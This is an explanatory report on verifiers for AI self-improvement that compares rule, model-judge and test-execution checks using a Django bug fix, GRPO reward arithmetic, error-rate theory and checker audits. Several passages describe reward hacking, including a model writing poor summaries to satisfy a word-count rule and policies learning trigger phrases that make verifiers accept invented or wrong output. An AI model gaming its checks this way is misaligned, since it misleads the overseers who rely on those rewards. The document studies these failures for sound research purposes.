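# Cost and feedback quality of verification methods for AI self-improvement: rule-based, model-based and real-environment checks compared

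## The three ways to check an AI system's work

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better by learning from its own attempts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process that runs without continuing human annotation and repeats, with each round building on the one before. The definition allows teacher models, outside checkers and automated evaluators, provided the loop runs by itself once someone has started it.

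That loop needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Developers have three broad options: a fixed rule, another model's judgement, or the result of running the attempt. These differ a good deal in cost and feedback quality, and the cheapest option that works for a school maths problem may be useless for a change to a large program.

### The loop

Each round has four steps. First, the system attempts a task. A complete attempt, including every action the system takes and every response it receives, is called a rollout. Second, a verifier, which may be a program, a model or an environment, returns a verdict on the rollout. Third, the training procedure uses the verdict to select attempts or to give each one a number, called the reward. Fourth, part of the system changes, and the next round starts from the changed version.

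In the simplest version, a language model answers many questions, a checker throws out the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers, training the model (called the "policy" in this role) to avoid them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes both methods with one formula that has three parts: the source of the answers, the reward they receive, and the algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the model. In its experiments, filtering answers from the original model worked about as well early in training as filtering fresh answers from the model being trained, but later the fresh answers gave much better results. The checker therefore has to run during training and handle the output of a model that keeps changing.

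The model's weights do not have to change. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Other agents store written lessons from past failures, or save programs that worked as reusable skills. An agent that rewrites its own code or standing instructions goes through the same four steps, and the verdict determines whether the rewrite stays. Bad verdicts do lasting damage here too, because a false lesson in memory misleads every later attempt that uses it.

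### One bug fix, three checks

Django is a widely used open-source framework for building websites in Python. In 2020 a user found that its date formatter, asked for a two-digit year, printed "3" for the year 123 where Python's own library prints "23" (Django's *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000* is the bug report). The repair came down to one line, which is still visible in the copy of the source at Code Climate. It divides the year by 100, takes the remainder and pads it to two digits:

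`return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, compare two AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for this bug. One contains the line above. The other contains this:

`return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`

The code crashes when given the number 476, although its method of padding the year to four digits and keeping the last two looks fine. The same file defines its own function named `format`, which expects a date, and Python calls that function instead of the built-in one.

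A rule check compares the text of a patch with the text of the patch that the developers accepted. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way. The reward, computed without running the code, is −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python text-matching function. On the changed line alone, the working patch scores 1.0 because it is identical to the reference, and the crashing patch scores 0.63. A third candidate, `return f"{self.data.year:04d}"[-2:]`, correctly does what the crashing line was meant to do but scores 0.60, so the rule ranks it below the crashing patch. Whole patches share more surrounding text, which would raise all these scores, but the function would still compare only wording.

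For the model-based check, Ugare and Chandra asked a language model whether the two patches would produce the same test results. The model could open any of the project's files but could not run its code. With a minimal prompt, it answered that the patches were equivalent because it treated `format` as the built-in function. A second prompt required it to state premises, trace each test through the code, and produce either a counterexample or an argument that none exists. With that prompt, the model found that the file defined its own `format` at line 340 and predicted the crash.

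An environment check installs Django with the patch and runs the tests. The test for years before 1000 passes with the working line and fails with the other, so the check requires no knowledge of how Python looks up names. But someone had to write that test, and the bug report's history shows that a maintainer marked the first version of the fix as lacking tests. The check also catches only the errors that the tests cover, so a patch that handled the tested years as special cases would pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for such gaps in a well-known collection of real software bugs by comparing patches that pass the official tests with the developers' own fixes. Two existing test generators revealed no differences in behaviour, but a purpose-built tool did.

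The Django bug is one well-chosen case. Ugare and Chandra also took 200 patches from a coding agent, half of them correct, and compared each check's verdicts with the results of real test runs. Text similarity was right on 73% of the patches, but its cut-off was chosen using those same patches, which inflates its score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 86% after reading the problem and the two patches once, and on 93% when it explored the repository under the stricter prompt. The model was given the correct solution and the tests, which are unavailable for many tasks.

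### Where the borders blur

Papers classify these checks in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) classes both matching a maths answer and testing code with a compiler as "rule-based rewards". *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise counts passing every test case as a rule. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, groups unit tests with exact-match checks because a program does the judging in both. Work on software agents tends to divide the checks differently. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, separate checks that execute code from checks that do not, which puts text similarity and language-model judges in the same group. In robotics, *No Free Checker* (2026) sorts roughly 150 verifiers by who or what supplies the judgement, so it has extra groups for humans and for scores that the policy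 computes about itself.

This report distinguishes environment checks from the other two types by whether they run the attempt, because running it requires someone to build and maintain a place to do so. A rule check is a fixed program that compares an output with a reference or a format without running the output. A model-based check is a verdict from a language model or a trained scoring model; a prompted language model used this way is called a judge. An environment check runs the attempt and bases its verdict on what happens, whether in a test suite, a computer, a training job, a robot or a laboratory. Unit tests therefore count as environment checks here, although the DeepSeek papers classify them differently.

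Some methods are harder to classify. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent operates ordinary desktop software, and a fixed program then inspects the state of the application. This is an environment check, since that state exists only because the attempt ran. The program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a judge working from the agent's action log and screenshots of the same runs. In *Dockerless* (2026), a model explores the repository with tools before it scores a patch, but it needs no working test environment, so its verdict is model-based. In the method of Raghavendra and colleagues, an agent explores a sandboxed copy of the repository to write a checklist, and a judge then scores patches against it without running them. This is also model-based, although it has some of the overhead of an environment check.

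Model judges can also receive test results as evidence, but their verdicts are not necessarily as reliable as those results. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with different outcomes. In one, official test results led five of six model reviewers to reject fewer acceptable patches. In the other, telling two judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

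Proof checkers are the hardest to classify. A program such as Lean reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and checks every step. Like a rule check, it is a fixed program, but it examines the whole proof and leaves no case untested. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) groups proof checkers with unit tests under execution, but they probably belong in a separate category. Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so if someone translated the original problem badly, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

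### Names for the errors

The model with the minimal prompt produced a false positive, a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, when it judged the crashing Django patch equivalent to the working one. A false negative is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2".

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and recall is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 40, of which 36 are correct. Precision is then 90% and recall is 72%, so the system trains on 4 wrong attempts and wastes 14 correct ones. The false-positive rate is 8% (4 of the 50 wrong attempts) and the false-negative rate is 28% (14 of the 50 correct ones). Subtracting both rates from one gives the Youden index J, which is 0.64 here. J is 1 for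 a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one.

All of these figures depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about the reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

### From verdict to learning

Many of the systems discussed here learn through GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, the verifier scores each one, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

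advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model, typically as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how GRPO drops that model and uses the group average instead. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs far more attempts per task, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

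If four attempts at a problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the rewards, though the developer has still paid for the attempts and the checks. To avoid this, *Nemotron-Cascade* drops maths problems that the policy always or never solved in the last pass through the data. It then puts back 10% of the never-solved problems and 1% of the always-solved ones, in case the policy has changed. About 90% of the training samples then carry a usable signal.

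A graded score rarely produces ties, but it can rank a crashing patch above a working one. In a group of two containing the crashing Django patch (0.63) and the correct alternative (0.60), GRPO's formula gives the crashing patch an advantage of +1 and the working fix −1. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so even a gap of 0.03 produces advantages this large. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division, which makes the update smaller but still favors the crashing patch.

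Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the example of a model that is asked for a summary within 300 words. The model can write a poor summary and still get full marks from a rule that only counts the words. Training on such rules alone lowered the model's scores on a test of human preference. One fix was to add points from a model of human preferences, but only for responses that had passed the rule.

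These kinds of checks predate GRPO. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (2021) used compilation and test results to weight the training of a bug-fixing network. Over the next two years, reward models trained on human preferences became a standard way to tune chatbots, and researchers began having agents revise their work in response to written criticism. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared rewards labeled "Rule" and "Model", with the model trained on the rule's results. The Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach popular in January 2025. A month later, Wei and colleagues applied the rule check to real software repositories.

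### What a check costs and what it gives back

Setup is done once per task or environment. For a software repository, this involves installing the right software versions, packaging them in a container (an isolated software environment) and finding or writing tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the limit of around 10,000 tasks in earlier training sets to the burden of running many containers. Wei and colleagues needed only the text of accepted patches and started from about 11 million proposed code changes. Checking also takes computation on every attempt, even without an environment. In one test, Ugare and Chandra's stricter prompt took about 28 steps per verdict, compared with 10 for the minimal prompt.

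Waiting time should be counted separately from money, because expensive processors may sit idle until a check finishes. In one *Nemotron-Cascade* setup, checking a batch of code took 1,172 seconds, and overlapping the checks with other work cut this to 416 seconds. Finally, running an attempt can have side effects, such as deleting files, sending messages, using up reagents or breaking a robot arm. A sandbox limits the damage but adds to the setup cost.

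Feedback quality depends first on accuracy, then on detail. A test suite read as pass or fail returns a single bit, and even a count of passed tests cannot separate two patches that pass the same number. *SWE-RM* (2025) gives this limitation as a reason for using model scores. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) splits an instruction into separate requirements, so a response that meets some of them earns partial credit. An error message can give more detail still, such as the line that crashed, although Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may read an accurate message and still blame the wrong cause. A finely graded score can also be inaccurate, as the Django scores show.

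Timeliness is how soon the verdict comes, both within an attempt and after it. *DeepSeekMath* got better results from scoring each step of a solution than from scoring only the end. Resistance to gaming is how accurate a verifier remains when a policy is trained against it. A verifier that does well on ordinary attempts may do badly after thousands of training rounds have shaped the policy's attempts to what it accepts. DeepSeek's researchers kept neural reward models out of *DeepSeek-R1*'s reasoning training for this reason. But choosing a rule or a test suite does not by itself make verification reliable. Gupta and Joshi, reviewing 58 studies, conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong work or reject right work depends more on what it tests and who built it than on which family it belongs to.

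## What theory says about cheap, imperfect checks

A verifier that makes mistakes can still train a good policy. Theory gives fairly exact conditions for this when the mistakes are random, but it offers much less when the policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors and J

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each attempt it accepts and 0 to each attempt it rejects. Let "truth" be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let FP and FN be the false-positive and false-negative rates. A wrong attempt earns the reward with probability FP, and a correct one with probability 1 − FN. Gupta and Joshi put both cases in one line:

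E[reward | truth] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × truth

The left side is the average reward given whether the attempt is correct, and the bracket on the right is the Youden index J. Every attempt earns FP on average, and correct attempts earn an additional J.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share s of the attempts is correct, that average is FP + J × s in expectation, so the subtraction leaves:

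J × (truth − s)

The flat bonus cancels because every attempt receives it. With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.85. In a group that is half correct, a correct attempt then scores 0.425 above the average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier. The signal is 15% weaker but still favors correct attempts.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is J/σ. This matters on hard tasks. When only 1% of attempts are correct, a perfect verifier rarely gives a reward, so σ is about 0.10 and the gap is about 10. The imperfect verifier gives more rewards, which raises σ to 0.23. Its J is still 0.85, so the gap falls to 3.6, only 36% of the gap with a perfect verifier.

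Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this signal through training with a mean-field analysis, which tracks average effects and ignores the luck of any one group. If p is the share of attempts that are wrong and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of their equation is:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every term on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is above 0, accuracy climbs towards 100%. When J is 0, the policy drifts in no consistent direction, and when J is below 0, wrong attempts take over. As long as J is above 0, noise only slows training. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed.

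Rad and colleagues' code-training test showed all three regimes, but it also showed that J alone does not determine how well training works. At a J of 0.3, a verifier with only false negatives trained a better model than one with only false positives. They link this to their formula for the last stage of training, but by that formula the verifier with only false positives should have done better. The σ in their main equation is a more likely explanation, because at the model's starting accuracy of about 13%, it makes the signal from the verifier with only false negatives more than twice as strong as the signal from the other.

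The result depends on several assumptions. Errors must be random flips whose probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Training must take small steps and use fresh attempts from the current policy. The policy must also solve the task occasionally at the start, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that never appears. The basic equation also leaves out the KL penalty, a common term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, accuracy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J means a lower final accuracy.

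### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. A test suite misses the same edge case every time, and a judge may overrate attempts that contain a particular phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic when it depends on what the attempt contains.

A verifier might accept any attempt that contains a certain stock phrase. If 5% of wrong attempts contain the phrase at the start of training, an audit will find a 5% false-positive rate, the same as if the errors were random. But an attempt with the phrase is rewarded every time. On a task that the policy solves 1% of the time, the phrase is more common than a correct answer and at least as well rewarded, so GRPO reinforces it. More attempts then contain the phrase, and the false-positive rate rises. Once all attempts contain it, they all receive the same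 reward, J is zero and learning stops, even though the initial J was accurate for the initial policy.

The effect on real performance depends on the behavior that accompanies the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", which they calculate by scoring attempts with a perfect verifier and averaging the resulting advantages over the attempts that contain the trigger. If it is positive, the trigger tends to accompany good work, and the policy improves for a while before it plateaus. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, rewarding the trigger drives out correct behavior and performance collapses. A rare trigger with a negative value usually fades before the policy learns it. In their arithmetic experiments, rewarding the word "python" taught models to invent program output, while rewarding "Certainly" mostly just added the word to sound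 reasoning.

Systematic false negatives do less damage because a policy can get more reward by avoiding them, so they mostly delay learning. But if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the policy has no signal to learn from there.

Not every systematic error is exploitable, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested naturally weak test suites and found that false positives did not grow on average during training, as the theory predicts for a positive J. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to solutions with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a static audit could identify. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is still no counterpart to the mean-field theory for exploitable errors. For now, a J of zero or less is a good reason to reject a verifier, but a positive J does not guarantee that training will work.

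### Why hard tasks need few false positives

In this invented example, the cheap check again has 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, and its errors are random. If the policy succeeds on half of 1,000 attempts, the check accepts 450 of the 500 correct attempts and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so 95% of the rewarded attempts are correct. If the policy succeeds on only 1%, the check accepts 9 of the 10 correct attempts and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 15% of the rewarded attempts are correct, even though the check's error rates are the same.

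*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect from Bayes' theorem for a verifier without false negatives. In the example, when 1% of attempts are correct, removing every false negative would raise the correct share of accepted attempts only from 15% to 17%. Reaching 95% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or accepting one in every 2,000 wrong attempts.

Taking more samples lets more bad tasks into a training set, even though these proportions stay the same. If the policy makes 64 attempts at a task it can never solve, there is a 96% chance that at least one wrong attempt passes.

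This is consistent with the mean-field result, which predicts learning at a J of 0.85, because random errors rarely reward any particular wrong answer. Each wrong answer earns a reward one time in twenty and each correct answer nine times in ten, and GRPO can learn from that difference over many groups. A developer who filters attempts once and trains on whatever passes doesn't get this averaging, and 85% of the resulting dataset is wrong.

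If an attempt costs 1 unit, the cheap check 0.01 and an exact check 5, then at the 1% level, using the exact check alone costs 6 units per attempt, or 600 per correct reward. Running the exact check only on the 5.85% of attempts that the cheap check accepts lowers the average cost to about 1.30 units per attempt. Since 0.9% of attempts then earn a correct reward, each correct reward costs about 145 units. Using the cheap check alone lowers this to about 112 units but also rewards 5.5 wrong attempts for every correct one.

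| Attempts that are correct | Rewarded attempts that are correct (cheap alone) | Cost per correct reward: exact alone | Cheap, then exact | Cheap alone | Wrong rewards per correct one (cheap alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 12 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 49% | 120 | 33 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 15% | 600 | 145 | 112 | 5.5 |

The two-stage check saves most on hard tasks, where the exact check would otherwise run almost entirely on failed attempts. At the 1% level, adding the exact check takes only about 33 more units per correct reward than using the cheap check alone, because generating the attempts accounts for most of the total.

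If two imperfect checks each pass 5% of wrong attempts and their errors are independent, only 0.25% get through both, but shared mistakes remove most of that benefit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Errors can also cluster by task, so a check that passes 5% of wrong attempts on average may pass almost all of them on a few tasks.

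The false-positive rate also depends on the model whose answers are being checked. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested the same verifier on answers from different models. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. On harder maths problems, a stronger verifier cut the false-positive rate from 42% to about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. In one training run, the error rate measured through the cheap verifier stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, a gap that only an independent check can reveal.

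Gaming raises the false-positive rate further. In the two-stage system, the exact check still keeps wrong attempts from being rewarded, but the saving from the cheap check disappears. If the policy learns to get 60% of its wrong attempts past the cheap check, the cost per correct reward rises from 145 to about 447. If nearly all of them pass, the cheap check adds cost and filters out almost nothing.

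The example also treats the 10% of correct attempts lost at the first stage as a random sample. They may instead share a feature, such as an unusual method that the designer of the cheap check never considered. Because the exact check never runs on those attempts, the policy would learn to avoid the method. Running the exact check on a random sample of rejected attempts would at least expose the problem.

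### Which verdicts to re-check

The same arithmetic shows where an expensive, exact second check is most useful. Of all attempts, a fraction (1 − s) × FP are wrong but accepted, and a fraction s × FN are correct but rejected. Dividing the first fraction by the share of attempts accepted, and the second by the share rejected, gives the expected number of errors found per exact check in each group.

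At the 1% level, about 85 of every 100 accepted attempts are wrong, while only about one in 940 rejected attempts is correct, so the exact check should be used on accepted attempts. If an answer-matching rule instead has no false positives and 30% false negatives, on a task that the policy solves half the time, all accepted attempts are correct, but so are 23% of rejected ones. The exact check should therefore be used on rejected attempts when the imperfect check misses correct work, and on accepted attempts when it passes wrong work.

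The choice also determines which errors the second check must avoid. If it re-checks rejections, it can only turn a "no" into a "yes", so it can add false positives but not false negatives. The reverse is true if it re-checks acceptances. Gupta and Joshi describe a system called TinyV that consults a small model whenever a rule check rejects an answer, which suits a rule that is too strict. They also note that nobody has reported the small model's false-positive rate, which matters most when re-checking rejections.

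Many cheap checks return a score rather than a yes or no. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy for these checks has two thresholds. This policy rejects attempts that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends those in between to the exact check. The proof assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the attempts scored 0.7 are correct.

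The thresholds come from choosing the action with the lowest expected cost at each score. Suppose an exact check costs 5 units, a wrong acceptance 20 and a wrong rejection 10. Accepting an attempt with a calibrated score w has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − w), which is below 5 when w exceeds 0.75. Rejecting it has an expected cost of 10 × w, which is below 5 when w is under 0.5. The exact check is therefore worth running only for scores between 0.5 and 0.75. A calibrated score is useless if it always falls in that range, so a good cheap check must also give scores outside it.

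Training changes the policy and therefore the calibration, so Kiyani and colleagues add an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as exact verdicts come in. It also sends a few randomly chosen confident cases to the exact check, because confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to several cheap verifiers with different costs and error rates, using an algorithm that learns which one to use.

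### The generation-verification gap

A system can also act as its own verifier, scoring its answers and training on the best of them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a mathematical account of when this works. They define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the answers after the model keeps or up-weights those with high scores, minus the average quality before. The improvement in one round is at least:

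generation-verification gap − error in the update

Improvement therefore requires answers that vary in quality, scores that tend to be higher for better answers, and training that faithfully reproduces the selected answers. The framework applies equally when another model verifies the answers.

In the worked example, when 1% of the model's answers are correct, filtering raises the correct share to 15%. The check accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 18. If the model could copy the accepted answers perfectly and the errors stayed random, two more rounds would raise the share to 77% and then 98%.

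Real models did not behave like this. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, whatever the size of the model. At that point the model's verdicts can no longer be used to pick out better answers. A likely reason is that the model has the same blind spots when it checks answers as when it writes them, so it misses the errors that remain after filtering. The variety of answers also fell. Rad and colleagues' equations predict some loss of variety even with a perfect verifier, because the correct method that starts out most common crowds out the others.

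The gap grew as the verifier improved and shrank as the generator improved. The smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any self-checking method, even when they solved a fair share of the problems. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which self-checking starts to work has probably changed. Combining checking methods helped because they made different mistakes.

Rajput and colleagues propose that if such a loop trains only on the mistakes its verifier catches, its error rate levels off near the initial error rate multiplied by the share of errors the verifier accepts. For example, if a model is initially wrong 40% of the time and its verifier accepts 12% of its errors, the error rate would level off at about 5%. They could not confirm this on language models because their training loop made the models worse.

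### The limit on repeated sampling

Some systems skip training and generate answers until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives cap the accuracy of this approach no matter how many answers the system generates. Extra attempts raise the chance that some answer passes without making a passing answer more likely to be correct.

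Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and b the probability that it is accepted at all. After N attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is:

(a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)^N)

The first factor, precision, is the upper limit on the success rate, because the second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as N grows. At the 1% level of the worked example, the success rate is 7% with ten attempts and just over 15% with a hundred. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred is correct, but the verifier cannot reliably identify it.

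As a result, a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through more sampling if the strong model is right more often on its first attempt than the weak model is among its accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a correct program does good. With this penalty, the best number of attempts on their coding problems was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

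Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among the accepted answers of weaker models, while Rajput and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers pass a verifier more often. These findings are compatible because the first measures a share of accepted answers and the second a share of wrong answers. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer of its accepted answers are wrong, even though each mistake is more likely to pass.

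Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't always help. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer with probability 0.9, accepts one-fifth of wrong answers with probability 0.7, and never accepts the rest. If half of all attempts are correct, a single vote gives a precision of 87%. With very many votes, the judge accepts every correct answer but also every wrong answer in that fifth, and precision falls to 83%. Iyengar proves that, in general, a majority vote lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

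A system can also submit the answer with the highest score. Its accuracy is then limited by the precision among the very top scores, which may be better or worse than the average. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) concludes more broadly that the shortfall depends jointly on what the generator can produce and on the verifier's errors. No fixed division of the budget between attempts and checks works well in every setting. Iyengar's method first measures the generator and verifier on a small labeled sample. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division in every main test, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test.

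### Limits on systems that approve their own changes

When a system rewrites its own code, a verifier accepts or rejects each new version. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic verifier that always finishes with an answer can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement) for all programs.

The proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The same problem arises if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, rather than judge every proposal, or if it uses random numbers and may err up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad program harder to write, but the program still exists.

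Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore the guarantee, because the gate can then run every candidate for a fixed number of steps and pick one that scores higher. The trick fails because it requires a candidate to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the candidate's time limit. But the guarantee covers only the score measured within the time limit.

Moser and colleagues show how far that score can diverge from real performance. For example, a program might be able to solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to finish within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update passed the gate, which made no errors in judging the measured score. Occasional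 tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

This drift is probably the more practical worry, since real systems already use time limits and the impossibility proof concerns only the worst case. Another option is to require a formal proof that each change is an improvement. Such a gate accepts only real improvements, but it must miss infinitely many of them. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a human.

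In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes two reasons a system may score higher after an update. It may find acceptable solutions faster, or it may be able to solve tasks that were previously out of reach. Lu defines a system's frontier as the set of tasks for which some solution could pass its verifier under any help or permissions its rules allow. Suppose the new version relies only on records of work that the old rules permitted, and its verifier accepts no task on a given record that the old verifier would have rejected. Then every task the new version solves by default was already inside the old frontier.

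Lu illustrates this with a search program that repairs small logic programs. When the search program was shown the input on which each failed repair went wrong, the average number of verifier calls fell from 1,094 to about 10, but the same 2,187 tasks were solvable either way. With narrower editing permissions, only 81 tasks were solvable, however good the search.

Repeating a check makes it more reliable but does not widen the frontier. If the repetitions are independent and each errs at most a third of the time, Lu's bound guarantees that a majority vote of 83 repetitions errs less than 1% of the time. The bound does not cover judges that share mistakes, because they are not independent. Choosing the best of many new versions needs a separate guarantee, because one of them may score well by luck. For that guarantee, Lu finds it sufficient to use fresh test tasks for each comparison, limit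 the total chance of error across the whole run, and allow for differences between the tests and real use.

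## Accuracy tests on answers, programs and proofs

Calculating J for a real verifier requires measuring its error rates. The standard method is to collect a fixed set of outputs, label each one correct or incorrect using a more trustworthy method, run the verifier on all of them and count its mistakes. The labels may come from people, from a stronger model or from running the outputs, and the measured rates are only as reliable as those labels.

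### Rules that compare answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and had language models write two responses to each problem, giving 8,000 responses. GPT-4o then labeled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human judgement (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93).

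The test ran three widely used maths checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three had a precision above 99%, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. On average, they accepted only 86% of correct answers (recall), and 78% on the hardest dataset. If half the attempts are correct, these figures imply a false-positive rate below 1% and a J of about 0.85, or 0.77 on the hardest dataset.

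The rules miss correct answers in forms that their programmers did not anticipate, such as "3 hours" when the key has "180 minutes". Recall was below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the generating model improved, because stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers are harder to match. This is awkward for self-improvement because the checker most often withholds rewards for correct answers on problems that the policy has only just become able to solve.

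Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% turned out to be correct. This figure is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate, so it depends on how good the policy is. They also report a false-negative rate of 10.4% for a rule check on MATH-500. If 85% of a policy's answers are correct and the checker rejects 10.4% of those along with every wrong answer, 37% of its rejections will be mistakes.

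In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without labeling anything. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejected rewrite is a false negative. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

The two lowest scores both came from the Math-Verify library. It accepted 79.9% of the pairs when set to read LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting maths, and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. The two settings gave different results on half of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. A checker sometimes accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. A few lines of code that clean up the text before comparing it would fix many of these errors.

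Real models do not produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so these percentages are not false-negative rates for training. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four figures cover somewhat different rewrites. Without the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to fill gaps in the data, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%.

One of the four configurations compares text first, then numbers, then symbolic algebra. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse the input, and accepted all the others. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have no false positives.

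The same configuration treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted the rest. Its overall false-positive rate was 16%, but that rate depends only on the share of large answers in the sample. On counting problems with answers this large, every off-by-one answer would earn the reward.

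### Judges with and without an answer key

A language model can recognize many forms of a correct answer that a rule misses. Huang and colleagues tested this on answers that one of the rule checks had rejected, about one in six of which were correct. On these answers, a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a precision of 79% and a recall of 59%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained specifically for verification, reached 90% and 86%. Running a small general model only on the answers the rule had rejected raised the whole system's recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

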